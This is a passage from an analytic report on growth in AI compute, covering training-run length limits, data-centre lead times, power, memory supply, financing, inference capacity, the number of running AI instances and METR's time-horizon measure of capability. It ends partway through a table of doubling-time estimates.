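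The leading companies have been increasing their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates, with more caution than usual, that OpenAI used 10–15% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, the total was probably under half. Smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems for recommending posts and targeting advertisements used much of the rest.

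OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster because newer chips did more computation per watt. It increased about fourfold a year, compared with roughly threefold for the world's total computing power.

A company's compute can grow faster than the total stock of chips only while its share of that stock rises, and the share can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI considers a case where two companies together start with 20% of the stock and quadruple their compute every year while the stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach 80% in about three years. Once they hold 80%, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the stock. Growth from a rising share therefore has to end, as does the growth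 that Jones attributes to the rising share of American resources devoted to research.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI breaks the growth of training compute into three factors, estimating a separate trend for each:

| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in a run | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
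| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× |

The factors multiply, so their combined growth should be 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41, or about 3.6-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 41% of that growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%.

The product is lower than the direct estimate of 4.17 because each trend is estimated from a different set of models. A developer may disclose the number of chips used to train a model, for example, but not the length of the training run. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, the product of the three grew 4.27-fold a year, which was not significantly different from the direct estimate. Developers may also be getting more useful work out of each chip, but among the 22 models with data on this, it increased only about 1.1-fold a year.

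The 4.17 figure is also lower than the headline rate of five, which comes from a different sample. The factors come from a broader sample, the ten models with the most compute at a given time since 2018, while the headline rate covers the top five language models since 2020. A forecaster who combines the factors from one sample with the total from the other will find growth that the factors don't explain.

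### When runs stop getting longer

A run that starts today is stuck with today's chips, methods and budget, while a rival that starts six months later can use better ones. Suppose that a company has to finish its model by a fixed date, and that chips, methods and budgets together improve at a continuous rate g. A run that starts L years before the deadline then achieves an amount proportional to

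L·e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. If the combined improvement is 7.4-fold a year, g is 2 and the best length is six months. Beyond six months, the extra time adds less than the improvements the company would have gained by waiting.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes that no developer will train a model for more than a year. It projects that frontier runs will reach that length around March 2029, with a 90% interval of February 2028 to November 2030 in the main calculation and 2026 to 2036 in the summary. If runs could last three years, they would reach the limit in 2031. Growth could also slow sooner, because the most aggressive scenario in Epoch's earlier work capped runs at six months.

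Once training runs stop getting longer, compute grows only through the number and speed of chips, and growth falls from 3.6-fold to 1.69 × 1.41, or about 2.4-fold a year. The doubling time rises from 6.4 months to 9.6, and over five years compute multiplies by 77 instead of 640. For frontier language models alone, Epoch AI estimates a drop from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year, with an interval of 2.3 to 4.3 for the slower rate. Growth remains exponential in both cases.

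Developers could avoid the slowdown by increasing the number of chips in a run 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. They might build larger clusters or split a run between sites, as the developers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 did. But they would then use up the available share of the chip stock sooner. Longer runs could also offset some of the slowdown, since the model above makes them worthwhile when progress is slower. If g falls from 2 to 1, the best run length rises from six months to a year. That doubles the compute of a run once but doesn't increase its growth afterwards.

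### The 3.4-month doubling time

An earlier default assumption about the growth of training compute did not hold. In 2018 OpenAI's *AI and Compute* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that this growth could not last because of the cost, the supply of chips and the engineering difficulty of making so many chips work together.

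If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, and the compute used in a run grows 11.5-fold each year, the cost of a run grows about eightfold each year. At eightfold growth, the cost would rise from $1 million to $260 billion in six years.

Actual costs rose much more slowly. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's more recent figure is 3.5-fold. If the old doubling time had held since 2020, training compute would have grown more than a millionfold in the time it actually took to grow 10,000-fold.

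Part of this difference may come from how OpenAI measured the trend. In 2022 Epoch AI found that the compute of notable models had grown only about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022, a period that includes all the years OpenAI studied. The faster growth from 2012 to 2018 may have been limited to a few record-setting systems that started from very small budgets.

Lohn and Musser were right that the rate could not last, but growth continued exponentially at a lower, still very fast rate. Epoch AI now recommends four- to fivefold growth a year as the baseline for forecasts, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups. How long growth can continue at that rate depends on how soon builders run short of time, electricity, components or money.

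### Lead times

Bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI, using figures up to mid-2025, estimated how long a company must wait for new compute at different levels of investment:

| Main constraint | Investment by one company | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
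| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. Investors don't know what a thousandfold expansion would earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and check the returns before each one. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Expanding in steps makes the delays accumulate, whereas ordering the whole expansion at once would in principle involve only one wait.

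Suppose a company triples its compute in each round of investment, and each tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the time a round takes. Each round then takes about half a year longer than the one before. If the first round takes one year, the first four take 1 + 1.5 + 2 + 2.5 = 7 years and multiply the company's compute by 81. If every round took one year, compute would grow 2,187-fold over the same seven years. Growth slows from threefold a year in the first round to about 1.55-fold a year in the fourth.

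This is self-limitation in the strict sense, because the company's compute grows more slowly as a result of its own size. Epoch AI applied the idea to OpenAI and calculated that continued growth at the past rate of 2.2-fold a year would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and that longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

Spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put the company's 2026 compute spending at $50 billion in testimony, three times the previous year's figure. Developers can also shorten lead times. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it has raised the money. Epoch AI accepts that the effect might be only half as strong as estimated, but doubts that developers can shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown.

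One year of high spending does not refute the argument, because some of the data centres paid for in 2026 will not be finished until 2028. Gigawatt-scale sites already take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. New chip plants take much longer, and that delay would matter towards the end of the decade if individual companies' investments reach around $300 billion.

Long construction times also make growth uneven. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, although Epoch AI found that plausible errors in the data could put the rate anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's researchers expected no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, and a return to the trend around the start of 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should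 reach 3.7 million. A forecaster who looked only at the period without growth might wrongly conclude that the trend had ended.

### Power

A training run's electricity needs rise mainly with the number of chips, because the power draw of each chip grows by only a few percent a year, according to Epoch AI. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity at the largest site grew 3.3-fold a year over nearly the same period, so computing capacity per watt grew about 1.4-fold a year.

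The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice the consumption of New York City. If the chip stock now grows 2.5-fold a year and computing power per watt continues to grow 1.4-fold, power demand will rise about 1.8-fold a year and reach roughly 100 gigawatts at the start of 2030. That would supply 100 million American homes, using Epoch AI's figure of a million homes per gigawatt. The consultancy McKinsey, cited by The Information, projects data-centre demand of up to 156 gigawatts by 2030, which is of the same order of magnitude.

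Power limits compute growth when builders use up the grid's spare capacity and have to wait for new plants. Epoch AI found that the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Sites with a ready grid connection are already scarce enough that Anthropic's building programme uses several developers in different power markets. Still, the sites planned to open by early 2028 would keep single-site capacity on trend, so power seems unlikely to halt growth before then. A general shortage is more plausible around 2030, though that date depends on how many plants utilities and data-centre companies start building now.

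Politics could limit data centres' power use sooner. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026, in an election in which many candidates opposed data centres. Observers expect the new majorities to make AI regulation a priority from January 2027. A law against new data centres could stop construction while electricity was still plentiful. Such a law would be an outside change, but it would also be partly self-limitation if large projects had provoked the opposition that led to it.

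### Memory and packaging

An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data. Manufacturers join them in a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI judges that all three inputs have been in tight supply since 2023.

In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of its capacity for CoWoS, the leading form of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Epoch AI concludes from this that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks that year. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because HBM and CoWoS are used mainly for AI chips, and AI companies would therefore account for most purchases even if supply exceeded demand.

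AI's shares of component production are better evidence of where growth can come from. AI companies can get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. If production stayed flat and AI's demand for logic dies grew by 70% a year, AI would take about four years to absorb the 88% that now goes to other uses. Few other buyers of memory and packaging are left to outbid, so growth there depends on manufacturers building new capacity.

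CoWoS packaging capacity has so far grown quickly. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, it rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, growing about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Epoch AI found that packaging was the worst bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, packaging fell from 19% to 15% of spending on AI chip components, while memory rose from 52% to 63%, according to Epoch AI. Memory's larger share could reflect more memory on each chip as well as higher prices.

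The supply of memory and packaging already limits chip output. This is self-limitation, since AI's own demand has used up that supply. Chip output can keep growing as long as the memory and packaging companies expand, but only at their pace. Turchin described how animal populations can overshoot their limit when they respond late to crowding. Delay creates a similar risk here, because factories that companies order during a shortage may open after demand has weakened.

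### Finance

Understanding AI reports that the combined capital expenditure of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months of the year, it equalled 2.3% of US GDP, compared with 1.33% in 2025. Analysts expected well over $1 trillion in 2027. Their earlier forecasts had been too low, and Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

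Until recently these companies could fund such spending from the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing at about 70% a year and their operating cash flow at 23%, according to The Decoder. At those rates the ratio of spending to cash flow rises by 38% a year, and spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. By that quarter, spending had exceeded cash flow at four of the five companies, all except Microsoft. Google's had done so for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. According to Understanding AI, AI companies including Google, Meta and Oracle sold or priced more than $300 billion of shares during 2026.

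Companies that run out of internal cash can still borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of loans for Anthropic's data centres and chips. Anthropic had announced the programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom agreed to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of that. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee, and lenders wanted 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. Another $15.2 billion went to five data centres, with Google guaranteeing the rent. The paper's conclusion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit seems fair for the next year or two.

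The guarantees are also the weak point of the case. Lenders trust Broadcom and Google because they have long records and varied income, but both companies also profit from the building boom. If AI revenue fell short, they would have to pay on their guarantees just as their own sales fell. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three cloud companies, called capital the main bottleneck, with a gigawatt of capacity costing as much as $50 billion. The amount investors will provide is also limited. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion in its most recent round but raised $11 billion, Understanding AI reports.

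Whether AI can eventually pay for its own growth depends on revenue. Industry-wide AI revenue reached an annualised $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times what it was a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Exponential View cited by Understanding AI. The five companies' capital spending annualises to $920 billion, though some of it is not for AI and much of it buys equipment that lasts for years. For now AI's growth is mostly driven growth, financed by older businesses and outside investors. If both growth rates held, AI revenue would overtake capital spending in about a year and a half, and the industry could begin to finance itself. There are signs that revenue won't keep up that pace. Anthropic's revenue grew much more slowly in the third quarter than in the second, and among 85,000 business customers of the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's services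 has barely risen since July. However, existing customers are spending far more.

Finance is a case of self-limitation if the size of the bill causes the slowdown. A rise in interest rates or a stock-market crash that began elsewhere would be an outside change. Faster growth would reach the financial limit sooner. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, spending would have to grow by about 68% a year for chip sales, measured in computing power, to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $4.7 trillion in 2030, more than 4% of today's gross world product. Fourfold growth would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year, to $19 trillion in 2030, or nearly a fifth of gross world product. On that path, growth would reach the limit well before the end of the decade.

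### The cases for persistence and for slowing

Sceptics have repeatedly expected compute growth to slow too soon. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year for three years, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million at the end of 2027. This rate was too low, even though the project's expectations of AI were among the more aggressive. The stock tripled in 2025, and it would reach about 137 million by the end of 2027 if annual additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Growth in capital spending has also risen, from about 70% a year to 118%. The causes of this growth are still present: companies are short of chips, revenue is rising faster than spending, and sites that will open in 2027 and 2028 are under construction. The leading AI companies also still use a minority of the world's chips, so their compute could grow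 faster than the world's stock for a few more years even if the stock's growth slowed.

The argument that growth will slow, even if nobody stops AI development, extends the same facts further into the future. Fivefold growth in training compute depends on longer training runs and probably on a rising share of the chip stock, and neither run length nor that share can rise indefinitely. Once both stop rising, training compute can grow no faster than the chip stock. The stock is already growing more slowly than it did in 2023, and its growth now depends on spending that rises by two-thirds every year.

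Epoch AI says the trends in training compute and cost appear set to continue through 2030. But in May 2026 it also published the view that compute scaling at the leading companies is unsustainable unless the world soon changes fundamentally, meaning that AI would have to speed up economic growth dramatically. Both views could be right about compute if revenue keeps multiplying. Otherwise, the second is more convincing for the years after 2028, because it follows from the size of the world economy and from shares that can't exceed 100%, whereas the first extends a trend whose recent part only the companies can see.

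For the next year or two, a reasonable default is that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, with wide error bars. From about 2028 to 2030, the better default is that its growth slows towards that of the total stock of computing power, currently about 2.5-fold a year. If capital spending stopped rising, growth would slow further. The same money would buy 49% more computing power each year as long as chips kept improving at their recent pace, so yearly additions to the stock would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months.

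## How the number of running AI instances grows

Each instance is a running copy of a model, but many instances usually share the same hardware and even the same stored model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does). The rack can use one set of weights to serve hundreds of tasks at once. When the tasks are short, total output rises with the number of tasks up to about 870. Beyond that, adding tasks doesn't raise output, and doubling their number halves the speed of each. A count of instances therefore means little without their speed, since the same rack could run 870 fast instances or 8,700 slow ones.

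### The instance count as a formula

The largest number of instances N that the world's hardware can run at once is

N = K·T / w

K is the number of chips available for running models. T is each chip's throughput, the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) it can generate per second with a fixed reference model and a fixed type of task. The work each instance needs, w, is measured in the same units. An instance that writes 35 tokens a second with the reference model has w = 35. If it switches to a model that needs three times as much computing per token and keeps writing at the same speed, w rises to 105.

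This is product growth, except that the growth rate of w is subtracted:

growth rate of N = growth rate of K + growth rate of T − growth rate of w

Suppose the number of chips doubles in a year, throughput per chip rises by half, and each instance needs 20% more computation. The number of running instances then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 / 1.2, or 2.5.

K depends on the world's stock of chips and on how developers divide them between running models, training and research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that division for five of the largest developers. A company can immediately increase its number of running instances by moving chips from training to running models, but only until it has no training chips left.

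The type of task matters more than one might expect. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens the world's 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips could have produced per second at the end of 2025 with Kimi K2.6. Dividing by its minimum acceptable speed of 35 tokens a second gives the number of instances:

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 570 million |
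| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 14 million |

The number of running AI instances varies 40-fold with no change in the hardware or the model. Before a model writes each new token, the chips must read a stored record of everything in its context, so an instance working through a large body of code takes up far more of a chip than one answering a short question.

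Throughput depends on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. Epoch AI assumes that a job takes as long as the slower of the two. Worldwide, arithmetic capacity has been growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. While bandwidth is the bottleneck, capacity for running models can grow at close to the faster rate, but eventually arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and growth slows to its rate. Epoch AI therefore puts growth at about 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length. Individual chip upgrades improve the two resources less evenly. Nvidia's GB300 rack has about one and a half times the memory and low-precision arithmetic of the GB200 rack it follows, but the same memory bandwidth.

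### Why births don't limit the count

Turchin's exponential law applies only when births are proportional to the number already alive. AI instances don't meet this condition because they are too easy to create. An operator with spare chips can start a million instances from one stored file at almost no cost, regardless of how many are already running. The number of instances stops growing when the hardware is full and can't rise again until someone installs more.

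A logistic model with a rising ceiling makes this precise. Let M be the number of instances the hardware can hold, growing at a constant rate g, and let b be the rate at which instances would multiply with unlimited room:

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/M)

If b is greater than g, the count N approaches (1 − g/b)M, which grows at the rate g. In the long run, the birth rate b affects only how full the hardware is. If instances could double every hour, b would be about 6,070 a year. If the ceiling M rises 4.6-fold a year, g is about 1.53, and the hardware would be more than 99.9% full. Copying ten times as fast would barely change the count and would not change its growth rate.

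Growth in the number of running AI instances is therefore driven from outside, by chip purchases and hardware improvements, and lasts as long as these keep up their pace. The number can also fall suddenly, since switching off a data centre stops every instance running there.

This argument holds only if there is enough demand to keep the chips busy. Epoch AI put demand in early 2026 at somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second, using rough proxies such as the token use of engineers at Apple and Meta. Google's token traffic and an estimate for all providers had both been growing about tenfold a year. If demand starts at a tenth of capacity and grows tenfold a year while capacity grows 3.4-fold, demand catches up in just over two years. The number of running instances grows tenfold a year until then and 3.4-fold a year afterwards. Anyone who had extrapolated the token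 counts would see a sudden slowdown, even though the growth rates of demand and capacity had not changed.

These estimates are very uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how big the models behind today's traffic are. Compute prices provide some further evidence. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute had historically fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. That suggests demand was already straining the supply of chips.

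Demand from a small group can grow much faster than capacity for a while. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. A year at that pace would multiply it by 4,096. Their use can grow this fast only while it takes up a small part of OpenAI's hardware.

### The loop from revenue to chips

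This driven growth could become self-reproducing, as it did for the company that rented out machines, if owners spend the revenue from their instances on chips that run more instances. Let a be the yearly revenue from a unit of capacity divided by the cost of building another unit. If owners reinvest all revenue and there is no wear or delay, capacity grows at the continuous rate a.

Todd estimates that an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, or about $17,500 for a full year. If building the same capacity costs $35,000, then a is 0.5 and capacity grows 1.65-fold a year before the owner pays for electricity and staff. At these prices, the loop alone could not have sustained the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales.

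Construction delays slow it further. If new capacity opens L years after the revenue that paid for it, that revenue came from a smaller fleet, and the growth rate g satisfies

g = a·e^(−gL)

With a = 0.5 and a two-year delay, g is about 0.28, and capacity grows only 1.3-fold a year.

Todd thinks that if AI could fully replace a remote worker, the rent on compute could rise towards American white-collar pay, about $50 an hour. That would raise *a* to 12.5. Capacity would then double every three weeks if there were no delay, or grow about 3.3-fold a year with a two-year delay. With that delay, a 25-fold rise in revenue per chip would raise the growth rate only about fourfold. Lenders can shorten the delay by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, as they have done for Anthropic, but growth then depends on how much lenders expect instances to earn.

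Growth also depends on whether each instance keeps earning as much when there are more of them. Todd expects no large fall in earnings per instance over the next four years, because the world has too little compute to flood the labour market. His argument is weaker for today's instances, which do a narrower range of work than the human-level remote workers he considers. Competition among them could bring down what customers pay long before they fill every office job.

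Revenue has grown quickly enough to make the loop plausible. Todd calculates that revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total, because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could continue, partly for lack of compute, and Anthropic's growth had slowed sharply by the third quarter.

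Compute spending has risen too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This spending also pays for training and research, so not all of it goes toward running more instances.

Revenue from running AI instances pays for only part of the growth in their number. Industry revenue is less than two-fifths of the largest builders' capital spending, so even if AI companies spent everything they earned on chips, most of the money would have to come from elsewhere. A fall in outside investment would provide a better test. If chip purchases then keep growing without it, revenue from existing instances will have begun to cover the cost of new ones.

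### The 4.6-fold year

Jason Li of Epoch AI gives the most detailed estimate of growth in inference capacity, the capacity to run trained models, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). Li compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2025. Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, rose 4.6-fold. Peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold, so agent capacity per unit of peak performance rose about 1.8-fold.

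A chip's peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents it can run, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that also covers memory and communication between chips. According to a Russian-language account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at the same time. Each request resembles an agent well into a long job, with 262,000 tokens of context already processed and stored, plus about 1,000 new tokens. This work favours chips with large, fast memory, fast links to other chips and support for low-precision arithmetic.

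Nvidia's Blackwell chips have all of these. By mid-2026 they provided half of the world's peak arithmetic but about 73% of its modelled capacity for agents. On the index, one GB300, from the improved Blackwell Ultra line, equals eight H200s from the previous Hopper generation. Customers who bought Blackwell chips therefore raised T as well as K.

The 90% interval for the yearly growth is 4.2- to 5.1-fold. It reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies shipped, but the index itself could also be wrong because it leaves out differences in software and in the efficiency of particular models. When Epoch AI checked the index against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the modelled throughput.

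An error of that size would not change the growth figure if it applied equally to every chip, because it would halve capacity in both years. If only Blackwell chips fell short, halving their contribution could lower the figure from 4.6 to as little as 2.9. The drop would be smaller in practice, because the mid-2025 total already included some Blackwell chips.

Other evidence points the opposite way. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis replays the recorded work of real coding agents on a system to find how many it can run at once without falling below set speeds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's results on a similar measure as 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a 41-fold difference compared with eightfold in the index. Speed targets may explain part of the gap, since a chip that barely reaches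 the required speed can run very few agents at once. Nvidia also has an interest in showing its new chips at their best. The direction of the change is well supported, but its size depends heavily on the task.

### Why that rate won't carry forward

Epoch AI expects slower growth than a forecaster would predict by extending the new 4.6-fold rate, for two reasons reported in the same Russian-language account.

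Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. Total capacity grew faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, because it started from a small base. On a scale where capacity in mid-2025 is 100, additions of 360 brought it to 460 a year later. If yearly additions keep growing 3.3-fold, the total will reach about 1,650 in mid-2027, which is 3.6-fold growth, and its growth rate will then approach 3.3-fold a year. By mid-2029 the total will be about 18,500, compared with about 44,800 if it had kept growing 4.6-fold a year.

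The second reason is that the 3.3-fold growth in additions includes an unusually large jump in chip design. Moving from an H200 to a GB300 multiplies capacity per chip by 8 in Epoch AI's model. The next step, from a GB300 to the VR200 on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, multiplies it by about 2.2. A company that replaced its chips one for one in the first upgrade would have to buy about 3.6 times as many chips in the second to repeat the eightfold gain.

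If chips' performance in running agents improved only as fast as their arithmetic performance from now on, yearly additions to capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales. Total capacity would grow about threefold in the year to mid-2027, and its annual growth would later approach 2.5-fold. A range of 3.0- to 3.6-fold for the year to mid-2027 seems more reasonable than 4.6-fold, although a surge in chip purchases could push growth higher. Growth would slow even without an outside event, because the switch from Hopper to Blackwell, which is better at running agents, raises capacity only once.

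### From capacity to an AI population

Some forecasters convert computing capacity into a population of AI workers. Todd estimates that an H100 can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5, the model OpenAI released in August 2025, and that all the world's compute could match the output of about 100 million human workers of that ability. The two estimates are consistent if about 10 million H100-equivalents are available, which is half the number sold by the end of 2025. Both are rough, and the number of workers per chip can be much lower when the model is demanding and has to run at a required speed. Nvidia's result was 1.4 agents per H200, a chip with more memory than the H100.

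Epoch AI projects that token supply will grow by a constant factor of 3.4 a year from 2026 to 2032, which would multiply it by about 1,500. The projection holds model size and context length fixed. In the formula, K and T grow while w stays the same.

Real users don't hold w fixed. The table starts from Todd's 100 million workers and shows the number after five years, for three rates of growth in capacity and three assumptions about the work each instance needs:

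| Growth in capacity per year | Work per instance constant | Work doubles yearly | Work quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 9.8 billion | 310 million | 9.5 million |
| 3.4× | 45 billion | 1.4 billion | 44 million |
| 4.6× | 206 billion | 6.4 billion | 200 million |

If the work per instance stays constant, even the slowest row gives more AI workers than there are people alive. If it quadruples each year, the number of AI workers falls in two of the three rows, even though the number of chips grows rapidly.

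Evidence suggests that w can rise quickly at the frontier. Todd reports that Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. If every user moved to such a model at once, the number of instances would fall by 80%, and capacity growing 3.4-fold a year would take about 16 months to make up the loss. Agents also work with longer contexts than chatbots do. The same budget can buy very different amounts of output depending on the model. Epoch AI calculates that the $300 a day that some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend on tokens buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

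Algorithmic progress has the opposite effect, because it lets smaller models reach the same capability. Epoch AI expects cheaper models to match today's frontier quickly. If the compute needed for GPT-5-level work halved every year, 3.4-fold annual growth in capacity would allow the number of GPT-5-level workers to grow 6.8-fold a year. Meanwhile, the number of instances of the best available model could stagnate or fall. Anyone projecting the "AI population" therefore has to state whether they are counting workers of a fixed ability or copies of the newest model.

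Total throughput, K·T, avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on how operators divide the hardware among instances. Ten instances that each need one unit of capacity use the same total as one instance that needs ten. Whether the larger instance accomplishes more than the ten smaller ones depends on the task and on what each model can do.

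## How capability is measured and on which scale its growth is steady

Researchers can count operations, chips and tokens, but capability has no natural unit. To measure it, they have to test models on tasks and choose a scale for the results, and that choice affects whether growth looks exponential. Forecasters mostly extrapolate two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best models' time horizon grows by a roughly constant multiple each year, while their ECI score rises by a roughly constant number of points.

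### From task times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A four-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks would take a person. The model may finish them in minutes, and METR doesn't count the time it takes.

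METR therefore needs to know how long each task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR set these times for the 228 software tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the suite it introduced in January 2026. METR timed software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts in total, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one engineer needed 30 minutes and another two hours, the task counts as one hour long. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used a time supplied by an expert instead.

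Each model then attempts the same tasks several times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time human experts take strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people t minutes, then

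ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The constant α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting p to 0.5 makes the left side zero, so the 50% time horizon h is

h = 2^(α/β)

A model with β = 0.6 and a horizon of four hours would complete 77% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39, which the model reaches on tasks 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 48 minutes.

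The trend comes from a second, separate calculation, which *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* sets out. METR draws a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the models' release dates:

log₂ h = c + m·(release date)

The slope m is the number of doublings per year, and 1/m is the doubling time in years. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the horizon estimates don't use release dates, so the exponential pattern is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

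### The published doubling times

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, follows METR's series from there to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR has published three main estimates of how fast the frontier moved along this series:

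| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4× |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
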